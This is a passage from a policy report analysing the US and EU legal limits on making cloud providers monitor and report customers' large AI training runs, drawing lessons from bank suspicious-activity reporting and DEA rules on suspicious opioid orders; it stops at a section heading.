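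Lu (2025) drew nearly the same line before Chatrie, arguing in *Compute Monitoring* that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect usage metrics, but that it does protect encrypted content. She compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting a text is more like translating it into another language, which earned no protection in the past. Lu responds, citing other commentators, that anyone can learn a language but nobody can realistically guess a modern encryption key. After Chatrie, her conclusion depends less on who is right, because a customer may have a privacy claim even in unencrypted files.

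A cloud provider might try to avoid the problem by writing consent to monitoring into its terms of service. Lu finds the courts divided on whether this works. In United States v. Bohannon (2020), a federal court in California held that a user had consented to Microsoft's search of his files by accepting its terms. But in United States v. Warshak (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that customers could expect privacy in their emails even though the provider had reserved a right of access. The large cloud providers' current terms state that customers control their own data, and they include no notice of monitoring for law enforcement. If a statute forced every provider to add such a notice, a court might also doubt that customers had freely consented to the monitoring.

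### What a cloud provider can refuse

A cloud provider has its own Fourth Amendment rights in its business records, and it has better arguments than the banks had in 1974 because of two cases decided since then.

Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guest information and show it to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral person review a demand before they faced punishment. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register. The city could still use an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without a judge, as long as the hotel could contest it before complying.

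The Court also refused to treat hotels as a "closely regulated" industry, whose premises officials may inspect more freely. It had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running car junkyards. Cloud computing is much less regulated than any of these, so a law that let officials open a cloud provider's records on demand would probably fail as the hotel rule did. Lawmakers could easily fix this by requiring providers to keep records and letting officials seek them with a subpoena that the provider can challenge.

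Regular reports are harder to defend than single requests. A 2018 New York City ordinance required home-rental platforms to send the city monthly reports on their listings and hosts. In Airbnb v. City of New York (2019), a federal trial judge blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He held that the platforms had a privacy interest in their customer records, partly because competitors could exploit the information. He also held that the city was unlikely to justify collecting such records in bulk without suspicion of any particular host.

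This is hard to reconcile fully with Shultz, where the banks also had to report without suspicion. Airbnb carries less authority because it was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, but a cautious legislator would try to satisfy both. In the earlier example, a cloud provider has 10,000 rentals, of which 60 are large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. A monthly report on all 10,000 would look much like New York's ordinance, while a report on the 60, triggered by a fixed amount of computing, would be closer to a report on cash transactions above $10,000. The law would also be easier to defend if it required only the customer's name, the dates and the estimated computing, and kept the reports from competitors.

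### How a private firm becomes an agent of the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A cloud provider therefore needs no warrant to inspect a customer's files for its own reasons. If it finds evidence of a crime and tells the police, they may look at what the provider has already seen. But the government cannot avoid the Amendment by ordering a company to search on its behalf.

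The Supreme Court applied this principle in Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989). Federal rules required railways to test crews for alcohol and drugs after serious accidents. The Court held that a railway carrying out those tests under legal compulsion acted as the government's agent, but it upheld the tests as a reasonable safety measure.

Lu describes three approaches that lower courts have taken when compulsion was less obvious. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The First Circuit considers how far the government started or controlled the search, and the company's main aim. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, a company becomes a state actor if it performs a public function, if the government compels the search, or if the two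 cooperate closely enough. A statute that orders cloud providers to scan customers' data would be strong evidence of state action under any of these approaches.

Firms that scan accounts for images of child sexual abuse have mostly avoided being classified as government agents because they scan voluntarily. Federal law requires them to report any such images they find but expressly does not require them to look. The Sixth Circuit relied on that distinction in 2020 when it held, in a different United States v. Miller, that Google was not a government agent. Another appeals court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had an independent business purpose. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been safe for the same reason as the reporting law, since cloud providers would have had to report foreign customers' training runs only when they knew of them.

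A duty to inspect training data would be different. Lu found no public sign that leading cloud providers inspect the content of the models that customers train. Providers could point to their acceptable-use policies, which already ban some malicious uses, but a court would have reason to doubt that inspections introduced in response to a new law served the providers' own purposes.

United States v. Ackerman (2016) adds two complications. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a known image of child abuse, and AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the Tenth Circuit held that the centre was either part of the government or its agent, although it is formally a private charity. The court also held that the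 analyst had gone beyond AOL's search by opening material nobody at AOL had examined.

The first holding matters for proposals, such as Seferis and Fist's, to pool cloud providers' records in a central body. The Constitution might still apply to that body even if it were set up as a private organisation, especially if a statute gave it special powers, as one had given the centre.

The second holding affects automatic alerts. The Ninth Circuit agrees with the Tenth that officials exceed a private search when they open a file that only software has checked, but Lu notes that the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed it. The Sixth reasoned that Google's matching was reliable enough that viewing the file afterwards revealed nothing new. That reasoning applies poorly to AI workloads, because a workload classifier estimates what kind of job is running, whereas image matching recognises copies of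 a known file. An official who opened the customer's code after a classifier's alert would learn much that the cloud provider did not know.

Even when a cloud provider acts as a government agent, its scan is unconstitutional only if it searches something the Constitution protects. A provider can add up a customer's chip-hours from its own billing records, so the customer probably has no Fourth Amendment claim, even if the provider does this only because a statute requires it. But a statute that made the provider read every large customer's training data would require a search of protected material, and officials could not get a warrant for thousands of customers they had no reason to suspect.

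The government could argue, as in Skinner, that public safety makes such searches reasonable without a warrant. But the railway tests followed specific events, in an industry already heavily regulated for safety. The Court was less tolerant in Ferguson v. City of Charleston (2001), where a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police. The Court held that a medical purpose could not excuse tests designed to produce evidence for law enforcement.

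In a criminal trial, a developer could ask the judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search. Judges usually do not exclude such evidence in civil cases. New York's penalty for a missing disclosure statement is civil, so a developer facing it would do better to challenge the monitoring law itself.

### Reporting facts and reporting opinions

Cloud providers could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lu expects a requirement to report a customer's name, payment details, training dates and computing use to pass this test.

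She is more doubtful about the duty, proposed in 2024, to judge whether a model could help with malicious activity. The cloud provider would have to predict what the model could do and decide which uses count as malicious, and both judgments are opinions. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It held that the law probably compelled protected speech and was likely to fail First Amendment scrutiny.

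The Zauderer test comes from a case about advertising, so a court might not apply it to a confidential report that only a regulator will read. Even so, the distinction between facts and opinions gives legislators another reason to ask for reports on customers who use more than a fixed amount of computing, rather than on customers suspected of a breach. Lu acknowledges that limiting reports in this way has a drawback, because the easiest facts to measure may not be the ones most closely related to danger.

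### Opening encrypted data

When a customer uses confidential computing, the cloud provider does not hold the encryption keys. A duty to inspect the workload would therefore force the provider to redesign its service first. Lu argues that this would also be compelled speech, because the provider would have to write software that contradicts its public privacy promises.

Her argument has three steps:

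1. Computer code can be expression. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covered encryption source code that a professor wanted to publish.
2. A law that makes a provider write code against its stated views on privacy therefore faces strict scrutiny, meaning that the government must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.
3. National security is a compelling interest, but a back door into every customer's data is not narrow. Few customers would be training a dangerous model, and those who were could add encryption of their own.

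The first step is the easiest to dispute. Junger concerned code as something for people to read, whereas a cloud provider would write a back door for machines to run, and scholars whom Lu cites regard such code as purely functional. The courts nearly had to decide the point in 2016, when Apple resisted an order to write software that would unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which has required telephone companies since 1994 to build networks that police can tap, is an awkward precedent for Lu. But it does not make a company decrypt messages to which it lacks the key, so it does not support a duty to break confidential computing.

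The Fourth Amendment is probably the better objection, since the government would still need a lawful basis for each search even if it had a back door. Lu would avoid both problems by limiting reports to objective usage figures and by favouring technology that shows a regulator whether a customer complied without revealing anything else, as a signed proof of a safety test might.

### The Stored Communications Act

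Even a report that satisfies the Constitution may break a federal statute. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts disclosures by companies that store or process data for the public. The Act appears to cover ordinary IaaS, although the operator of a data centre with a single tenant might argue that it does not serve "the public".

The Act bars these companies from knowingly giving customer records to a US federal, state or local authority unless an exception applies. "Records" here means information other than the contents of communications, so it includes the usage figures that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect. The authority can compel disclosure, but it needs different legal process for different information:

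| Information | What the authority normally needs |
|---|---|
| Name, address, length and type of service, source of payment | A subpoena |
| Other records, such as detailed usage logs | A court order based on specific facts, for a criminal investigation |
| Contents | A warrant, in current practice |

These procedures assume that the investigator has already identified a customer, so they do not fit a standing duty to report customers unknown to the authority. A regulator pursuing a purely civil breach, such as a missing disclosure statement, could not use the court order in the second row.

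The exceptions for voluntary disclosure help only a little. A cloud provider may disclose records with the customer's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. An unregistered training run would rarely be such an emergency. Providers could obtain consent through their standard terms, an approach New York City's rental ordinance relied on, but an authority's legal basis would then depend on those contracts.

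Congress made online services report child-abuse images and wrote a matching exception into the Stored Communications Act so that reporting would not violate the Act. An AI reporting statute would need a similar exception that specified which records a cloud provider must send and to whom. The exception should also cover answers to follow-up questions, because a provider might otherwise be able to file a report but need a subpoena to explain it.

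If a state such as New York ordered cloud providers to send it usage records that federal law forbids them to disclose, the federal law would prevail. A federal agency acting only on a presidential order would also have weak legal authority to require such disclosure, which would have been a difficulty for the 2024 proposal. Customers can sue over knowing violations of the federal law, but good-faith reliance on a statute is a complete defence.

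The Act's ban on giving records to a "governmental entity" covers only American authorities, and the Act allows providers to disclose non-content records to anyone else. As far as the Act is concerned, an American cloud provider could send the European Commission a chip-hour total that it could not volunteer to the US Commerce Department.

### General monitoring under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to firms that store information for customers, including cloud providers. Article 8 forbids any general obligation on them to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively seek facts that indicate illegal activity. A duty to count chip-hours might fall outside the ban on monitoring obligations, because chip-hours are the provider's own measurements rather than information a customer has stored. But counting them to find unregistered models is a way of seeking facts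 about illegal activity.

Whether this is forbidden depends on whether the monitoring is "general". In Scarlet Extended v. SABAM (2011), under an earlier law with the same ban, the EU's Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made an internet company filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, indefinitely and at its own expense. In Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook (2019), the Court allowed national judges to order the removal of copies of a particular defamatory post, because Facebook would be searching for content a court had already identified.

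A check on large AI customers falls between these cases. A law requiring a cloud provider with 10,000 rentals to run a classifier on every customer's telemetry would resemble the filter in Scarlet. Requiring a closer look only at the 60 rentals above a fixed amount of computing probably would not count as general monitoring, because the provider would identify those 60 from its billing records and would not inspect the other 9,940 further.

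The opposing argument is that the provider would still be searching for unknown offenders, since nobody had identified any of the 60 as a suspect. The preamble to the Digital Services Act permits monitoring "in a specific case", and a permanent rule for a class of customers may not qualify. The safest design would require the cloud provider to report the 60 customers and their totals, and leave the Commission to determine which had broken the law. The EU, but not national parliaments, could also create an express exception in a later law, as long as it respected fundamental rights.

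Article 18 requires a cloud provider that suspects a threat to life or safety to promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them the relevant information it has. It does not require the provider to look for such threats. Article 18 would probably apply if a customer's employee warned the provider that her company was training a model to help it carry out a poisoning.

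### Data-protection conditions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. It usually doesn't cover a company's total chip-hours, but it does cover the names of the company's directors and owners, its employees' logins, and the accounts of self-employed people.

A cloud provider may process such data to meet a legal obligation, but only if EU or national law imposes that obligation and it is proportionate to a public aim. The provider must also collect no more than it needs and delete it when the need ends. Copying the passports of the directors behind 60 very large rentals would be easier to justify than copying those of everyone behind 10,000 rentals. Record-keeping duties must also be proportionate. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies retain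 data on practically everyone's communications for at least six months. A log of chip numbers reveals far less, but a duty to store every employee's connections for years might meet similar objections.

The rules for training data are stricter. If the data contain personal information, the cloud provider is normally a "processor", which may handle that information only on the customer's instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. In that case, the provider must tell the customer about the legal requirement before processing the data, unless the law forbids such notice for an important reason of public interest. Legislators who wanted secret inspections would therefore have to prohibit the notice in the law itself.

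An American reporting duty would not meet these conditions for customers in Europe. A foreign statute is not a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, and a foreign authority's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. The EU's Data Act similarly requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data where access would conflict with EU or national law.

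European law also gives customers a strong argument against back doors. In Podchasov v. Russia (2024), which concerned an order for the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages, the European Court of Human Rights held that a duty to weaken encryption for all users was disproportionate. The court is separate from the EU but influences its law. A narrower rule for AI companies might be upheld because a training run is not a private conversation, but a general back door into a cloud service would also affect ordinary users.

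### Whether Commerce had the authority

The November 2026 export rule raises a different question about whether Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to issue it. In an earlier rule, BIS (2025) cited section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act as its authority to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers. The Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

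The argument for the rule follows from that definition of a transfer. When a Malaysian data centre first gives a Chinese-owned tenant access to 800 H100s, the chips have a new user, which fits the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since the tenant's parent company already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

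Opponents answer that the tenant receives a service, not an item, which was the bureau's position for years. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand the bureau's authority from the export of chips to services that non-American companies provide. The Act lets the bureau control some activities other than exports, but only those of US persons and only for listed purposes such as nuclear weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence, and Congress has not added cloud computing to the list.

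The failed Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau supported, also helps the opponents because, according to WilmerHale, Congress described the bill as an expansion of the bureau's authority. Courts usually treat a bill's failure as weak evidence, since legislators may back a bill merely to remove doubt. Since Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), federal judges interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, and they give more weight to a reading the agency has held consistently. The bureau's change of position is therefore more damaging than the bill's failure.

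Some parts of the rule are legally safer than others. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) separates the rule's controls on exporting chips from its restrictions on using chips already abroad. An American seller that ships 1,000 chips to a data centre, knowing that a Chinese company will use them, is exporting an item, and regulating such exports is well within the bureau's traditional power. The bureau's case is weaker against a foreign operator that lets a new tenant use existing chips, because it depends on treating remote access as a new end use or end user.

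It is weakest against a data centre that served Chinese companies before the rule and continues to do so, since neither the use nor the user has changed. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences for these data centres would lift. The bureau can reply that its 2023 rule already covered some of the data centres, but that reading is disputed.

A court may not settle the matter soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal rules. A company would have to argue that the bureau had acted wholly outside its powers, or wait for a penalty and raise the point in its defence. A foreign data centre operator that needs more American chips has good reason to apply for a licence rather than challenge the bureau.

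Even if the bureau won, its export powers would not let it demand reports on American developers using data centres in the United States. Order 13984, the basis for the 2024 proposal's identity checks, would not help much either, because it relies on an emergency-powers statute that deals with foreign threats and foreign interests in property. Congress would have to pass a new law to make cloud providers report domestic customers, and could add the exception to the Stored Communications Act at the same time.

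## Duties to report suspicion in banking and drug distribution

American banks must tell the government when they suspect a customer of a crime, and drug wholesalers must report suspicious orders from pharmacies. A rule requiring cloud providers to report suspected violations would be similar, because it would also make private firms judge their own customers. Banks file millions of reports a year, and nobody knows how many are useful, whereas some drug wholesalers reported almost nothing during the opioid epidemic and kept shipping.

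### From alert to report

A bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Suppose a restaurant owner pays $9,500 in cash into her account on each of four days. No single deposit triggers the automatic report on cash transactions above $10,000, but the total is $38,000, and dividing cash to avoid that report is itself a crime. The bank would normally proceed like this:

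1. Its monitoring software notices the pattern and produces an alert. A cashier could also raise one.
2. An analyst looks at the alert and either closes it or opens a case.
3. An investigator goes through the account's history and may ask the owner about her business. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* describes this stage as laborious.
4. The bank decides whether the legal test is met. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, a bank must file if transactions add up to $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from illegal activity, among other grounds.
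5. The bank files within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report lists the transactions and explains in words why they look wrong.

The phrase "has reason to suspect" means that a bank can break the law by failing to become suspicious when it should have. The bank does not have to prove a crime, and it may keep the customer.

The bank is not allowed to tell the restaurant's owner about the report. According to GAO, the Justice Department's explanation is that secrecy encourages banks to report fully. But secrecy disadvantages customers who have an innocent explanation. If the restaurant had catered four weddings for cash and the bank never asked, the owner would not learn that there was anything to explain.

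She also could not sue the bank over the report. A safe harbour in the Bank Secrecy Act protects banks and their staff from civil claims for filing a SAR or for keeping it from the customer, even if a contract promised confidentiality. Federal appeals courts disagree about mistaken reports. In Lopez v. First Union (1997), the Eleventh Circuit protected only banks that suspected a crime in good faith, while in Stoutt v. Banco Popular (2003), the First Circuit found no such condition. Neither reading protects a bank that fails to report, so a bank risks much more by missing a guilty customer than by reporting an innocent one.

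### Who uses 4.8 million reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. That is about 13,000 a day. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million. Both sources show a rise, but their totals differ by 700,000, a gap that the different twelve-month periods are unlikely to explain.

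In 2021, Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on how often suspicious activity reports (SARs) led to arrests and convictions. The department's first report contained none of the new statistics because the agencies it asked did not have them. Officials told GAO that one investigation may involve reading more than 100 SARs, and that their case systems do not record which SAR supplied a piece of evidence. Because SARs are secret, prosecutors seldom mention them in court papers, which makes their use even harder to track. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) recommended that the department lead an effort to produce government-wide figures on the results of investigations, and the recommendation was still open in 2026.

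The remaining measures are partial. One comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and another from a survey of six federal agencies in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). FinCEN also publishes figures from IRS-CI, the tax agency's criminal investigators. Some of these cover all reports under the Bank Secrecy Act, including the automatic ones on cash transactions.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
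|---|---:|---|
| SARs from the banks studied that drew a follow-up from law enforcement, 2017 (Bank Policy Institute) | About 4% | Use that the bank never hears about |
| Federal personnel surveyed who used the reports, 2015–2018 (GAO) | Over 72% | How many reports they used |
| IRS-CI investigations that began with a report, 2025 (FinCEN) | 11.7% | Other agencies |
| IRS-CI investigations whose main subject had a report on file, 2025 (FinCEN) | 88.6% | Whether the report made a difference |

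Investigators use the reports in two ways, which helps reconcile these results. Sometimes a report gives them a new suspect, but more often they already have a name and search the database for it. Authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, so a report that nobody has opened for three years can still be useful.

Defenders of the system rely mainly on this later use. IRS-CI's chief, Guy Ficco, also claims in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* that bank filings are often the first sign that something is wrong. His agency's figures support the argument about later use better than this claim, since about eight in nine of its investigations began some other way. FinCEN also describes 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for an award, in which investigators reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 437 per case. Agencies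 chose those cases for their success, so the cases show that the reports can be valuable but not how often they are.

FinCEN's own survey is even weaker evidence. About 90% of the users who responded in 2025 said the data helped them identify new leads, but GAO reported that earlier surveys had response rates of 2% to 10%, and people who find a database useful are probably more willing to answer questions about it.

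Reports that require no judgement can go unread as well. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Part of the problem is the $10,000 reporting threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

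### What the reports cost

GAO estimated the direct cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at 11 banks in 2018. The cost ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at one of the largest banks. It was about 2% of operating expenses for the three smallest banks and 0.6% for the three largest. On average, checking customers accounted for 29% of the cost and reporting for 28%. GAO chose the banks for variety, so these averages may not hold for the whole industry.

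The time each report takes is disputed. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* compares the 21.41 hours found in a Bank Policy Institute survey with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours. Much of the difference is probably due to the two figures counting different tasks. Consumer Finance Monitor describes a complaint that the official estimate omits reviewing alerts and turning them into cases. If each of the 4.8 million SARs took 21.41 hours, they would occupy about 51,000 people full time. That is surely too high, because many reports are simpler than those of large banks, but it shows that most of the work comes before anyone fills in the form.

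### Why higher fines can yield worse information

The best-known explanation for the volume of reports comes from *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011), which models a bank that watches transactions and a government that uses the bank's reports to choose whom to investigate. The bank can be fined if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, and it cannot easily prove afterwards that the transaction had looked harmless.

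In a simplified version, the bank files whenever

chance that the transaction is laundering × expected fine for silence > cost of filing

The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the failure to report. Suppose filing a report costs $1,000 and a bank has three groups of transactions. The first contains 100 transactions, each with a 40% chance of being laundering. The second contains 1,000 at 4%, and the third 10,000 at 0.4%. Each group therefore contains 40 laundering transactions on average.

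| Expected fine | Bank files above | Reports filed | Laundering among them | Share of reports |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| $50,000 | 2% | 1,100 | 80 | 7.3% |
| $500,000 | 0.2% | 11,100 | 120 | 1.1% |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports every laundering transaction. But if the agency can investigate only 100 reports and cannot tell strong ones from weak ones, it finds 40 cases under the lowest fine, about seven under the middle one and one under the highest. The bank knew which 100 transactions were most suspicious, but filing so many reports hides this from the agency. With no fine, the bank would file nothing, so the best fine is between zero and the highest. Takáts also suggested charging banks a fee for each report, which would make them hold back the weak ones.

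A lower cost of filing has the same effect as a higher fine, because only their ratio matters. Richards, a practitioner quoted by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to produce more suspicious activity reports (SARs), but not necessarily better ones. This model supports his prediction unless the agents also improve the bank's judgement of which transactions are suspicious.

Takáts found some support in American data from after 2001, when fines rose, banks filed more reports and prosecutions for laundering fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, since many investigators moved to counter-terrorism in the same years. A lawyer at Adams & Reese also recalls that many suspicious activity reports rested on unusual but lawful activity, with little to connect it to a crime.

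The most direct contrary evidence comes from Italy, where Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This does not refute Takáts, because an inspector can make a bank look harder at its customers, whereas a bank can respond to a larger fine by lowering its standard for filing. It suggests that a regulator can get more good reports by checking how a firm monitors instead of punishing each missed report more severely.

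The model also fits only one of the two uses of SARs. The other 4.8 million reports hinder an agent who is looking for a suspect, but they don't much hinder one who already has a suspect's name to search for.

### TD Bank

TD Bank, then the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. It agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty, and another regulator capped the size of the bank's American retail business.

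The bank's main failure was that it did not monitor most of its transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, its software excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries payroll and bill payments. Westfair Online reports that this left out 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Executives knew of weaknesses in the programme but kept to what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* adds that executives prioritised convenience for customers.

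One launderer moved more than $470 million through TD Bank, much of it in cash, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Prosecutors said he had tried other banks and found TD's policies the most permissive. The stricter banks had apparently put him off, which gives defenders of the system some evidence of deterrence that counts of filings would not capture. But he kept laundering money at a different bank, so the case is also evidence of displacement.

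TD's case also suggests that fear does not make every bank report too much. Its failures dated back to January 2014, more than a decade before its plea. A large fine that may come in ten years has a small expected cost today, and an executive can save money every year until then.

A duty to report suspicions does little if a firm can avoid forming them. US banks must monitor transactions as well as report suspicious ones, yet TD Bank still left most of its transactions unmonitored. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only training runs that a cloud provider knew about, so a provider could have complied while deliberately avoiding learning about them.

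### Reform since 2025

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to discourage defensive filing. They told banks that cash deposits just under $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, and that a bank need not write down its reasons each time it decides not to file. The restaurant owner's bank would still need to consider whether she was trying to avoid the cash report.

FinCEN (2026) followed in April with a proposal to let banks concentrate their anti-laundering work on higher-risk activity. A programme could count as effective without catching every illicit transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The changes would apply 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not change the rules on SARs and cash reports. FinCEN also states in the proposal that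 it has postponed SAR duties for investment advisers until January 2028.

Raising the dollar thresholds would cut the number of reports more directly. FinCEN calculated for GAO's 2020 report that doubling them would have removed 65% of cash reports in 2018 but only 21% of suspicious activity reports (SARs). Most SARs evidently concern sums well above the minimum, so their number depends more on how banks interpret "suspicious" than on the threshold.

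### Suspicious orders of controlled drugs

Wholesalers that sell opioids such as oxycodone and hydrocodone to pharmacies must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Since the 1970s, DEA regulations have required them to run a system that identifies suspicious orders and to report those orders. The regulations list unusual size, unusual frequency and substantial departure from the normal pattern as signs that an order is suspicious.

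A wholesaler must then either refuse the order or investigate it, and may ship the drugs only if it finds that they are unlikely to reach the illegal market. Banks have no equivalent general duty to stop a transaction they report.

In one respect, drug wholesalers are more like cloud providers than banks are. A bank earns fees on an account, but wholesalers and firms that rent out chips sell the product they have to monitor, so a wholesaler loses a sale whenever it stops an order.

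Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017) describes how one wholesaler handled this conflict. In 2008 the DEA accused Masters of failing to report orders from rogue internet pharmacies. Masters paid $500,000 to settle and installed a computer program that set each pharmacy's monthly limit for each drug at its highest monthly total in the previous six months. The program held any order that took the pharmacy over the limit in a 30-day period, along with orders of unusual frequency or timing. Staff then had to call the pharmacy, verify its explanation and compare the order with what the pharmacy had dispensed.

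If a pharmacy's highest month was 10,000 oxycodone tablets and a new order would bring its 30-day total to 12,000, the program would hold the order. Masters employees sometimes deleted such an order or reduced it until it no longer triggered the hold. At other times they accepted whatever the pharmacy told them. Even when a pharmacy's answers confirmed the suspicion, Masters did not always report the order. The DEA found hundreds of failures to report or investigate held orders and revoked the company's registration.

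The main question in the case was how much evidence makes an order suspicious. An administrative judge had decided that Masters had to report an order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs. The head of the DEA said that an order can be suspicious on far less evidence than that, and the appeals court agreed. Any order held back by the program counted as suspicious unless the staff dispelled the suspicion.

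This reading is easy to enforce, because an inspector can compare the held orders with the reports. But a company can reduce its duties by building a less sensitive alarm. Masters' limit was already lenient for pharmacies that had always bought far too much, since they would have had high limits and might never have exceeded them.

Lawyers for the industry objected to the outcome. A commentary in National Law Review predicted that almost all wholesalers would have to change how they report and doubted that the extra reports would help the DEA. FDA Law Blog complained that the agency had developed its standard through conference talks, settlements and individual decisions, without a clear regulation. That complaint has some merit for borderline orders, but it does not excuse employees who edited orders to get them past their own company's program.

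### What wholesalers reported and shipped

Masters was much smaller than McKesson, one of the three companies that dominate the American market. The Justice Department alleged that McKesson's Colorado warehouse filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported only 16 as suspicious, all connected with one customer it had recently dropped. McKesson had already paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar allegations. In 2017, when its annual revenue was nearly $200 billion, it paid $150 million and agreed to suspend sales of controlled drugs from several warehouses.

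A U.S. House committee found in 2018 that wholesalers had sent 20.8 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia. That was about 7,200 pills for each of the town's roughly 2,900 residents. Customers also came from outside the town, but that was one of the signs of illegal sales that wholesalers were supposed to look for.

Some wholesalers reported many orders, but too late for the reports to be useful. They sent the DEA monthly lists of unusually large purchases that they had already shipped. In 2007, the agency told the industry that such lists did not satisfy the rule, which requires wholesalers to report suspicious orders when they discover them.

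The DEA made poor use of the information it did receive. Manufacturers and wholesalers also had to report each sale of the main prescription opioids, so the agency had figures for the pills going to towns like Williamson while the epidemic grew. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the crisis. Its central database of suspicious orders contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 registered manufacturers and wholesalers, because the others sent theirs to local offices. Congress had ordered a central database for all suspicious order reports in 2018.

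McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed in 2021 to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also bars their sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders and sets up an independent clearinghouse to combine the companies' shipment data, so that a pharmacy cannot avoid scrutiny by splitting its orders to stay below each wholesaler's limit. The central body that Seferis and Fist propose would do the same for training runs split across cloud providers. Banks have a looser, voluntary arrangement for sharing suspicions with one another. FinCEN counted more than 65,480 SARs that referred to this arrangement in fiscal year 2025, or about 1.4% of the total.

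How much harm the wholesalers caused is still in dispute. In 2022, a federal judge in West Virginia rejected a claim by the city of Huntington and its county, partly because doctors had written the prescriptions. An appeals court overturned his decision in October 2025. Some evidence suggests that too much caution also causes harm. The New York Times reported in 2023 that pharmacies were struggling to get medicines for patients with valid prescriptions, because wholesalers had tightened their limits after the settlement and would not reveal them.

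The duty to halt an order has an advantage over the duty to report it because it works even if no official reads the reports. If wholesalers had refused the orders they should have reported, the DEA's scattered files would have mattered much less.

### What carries over to cloud providers

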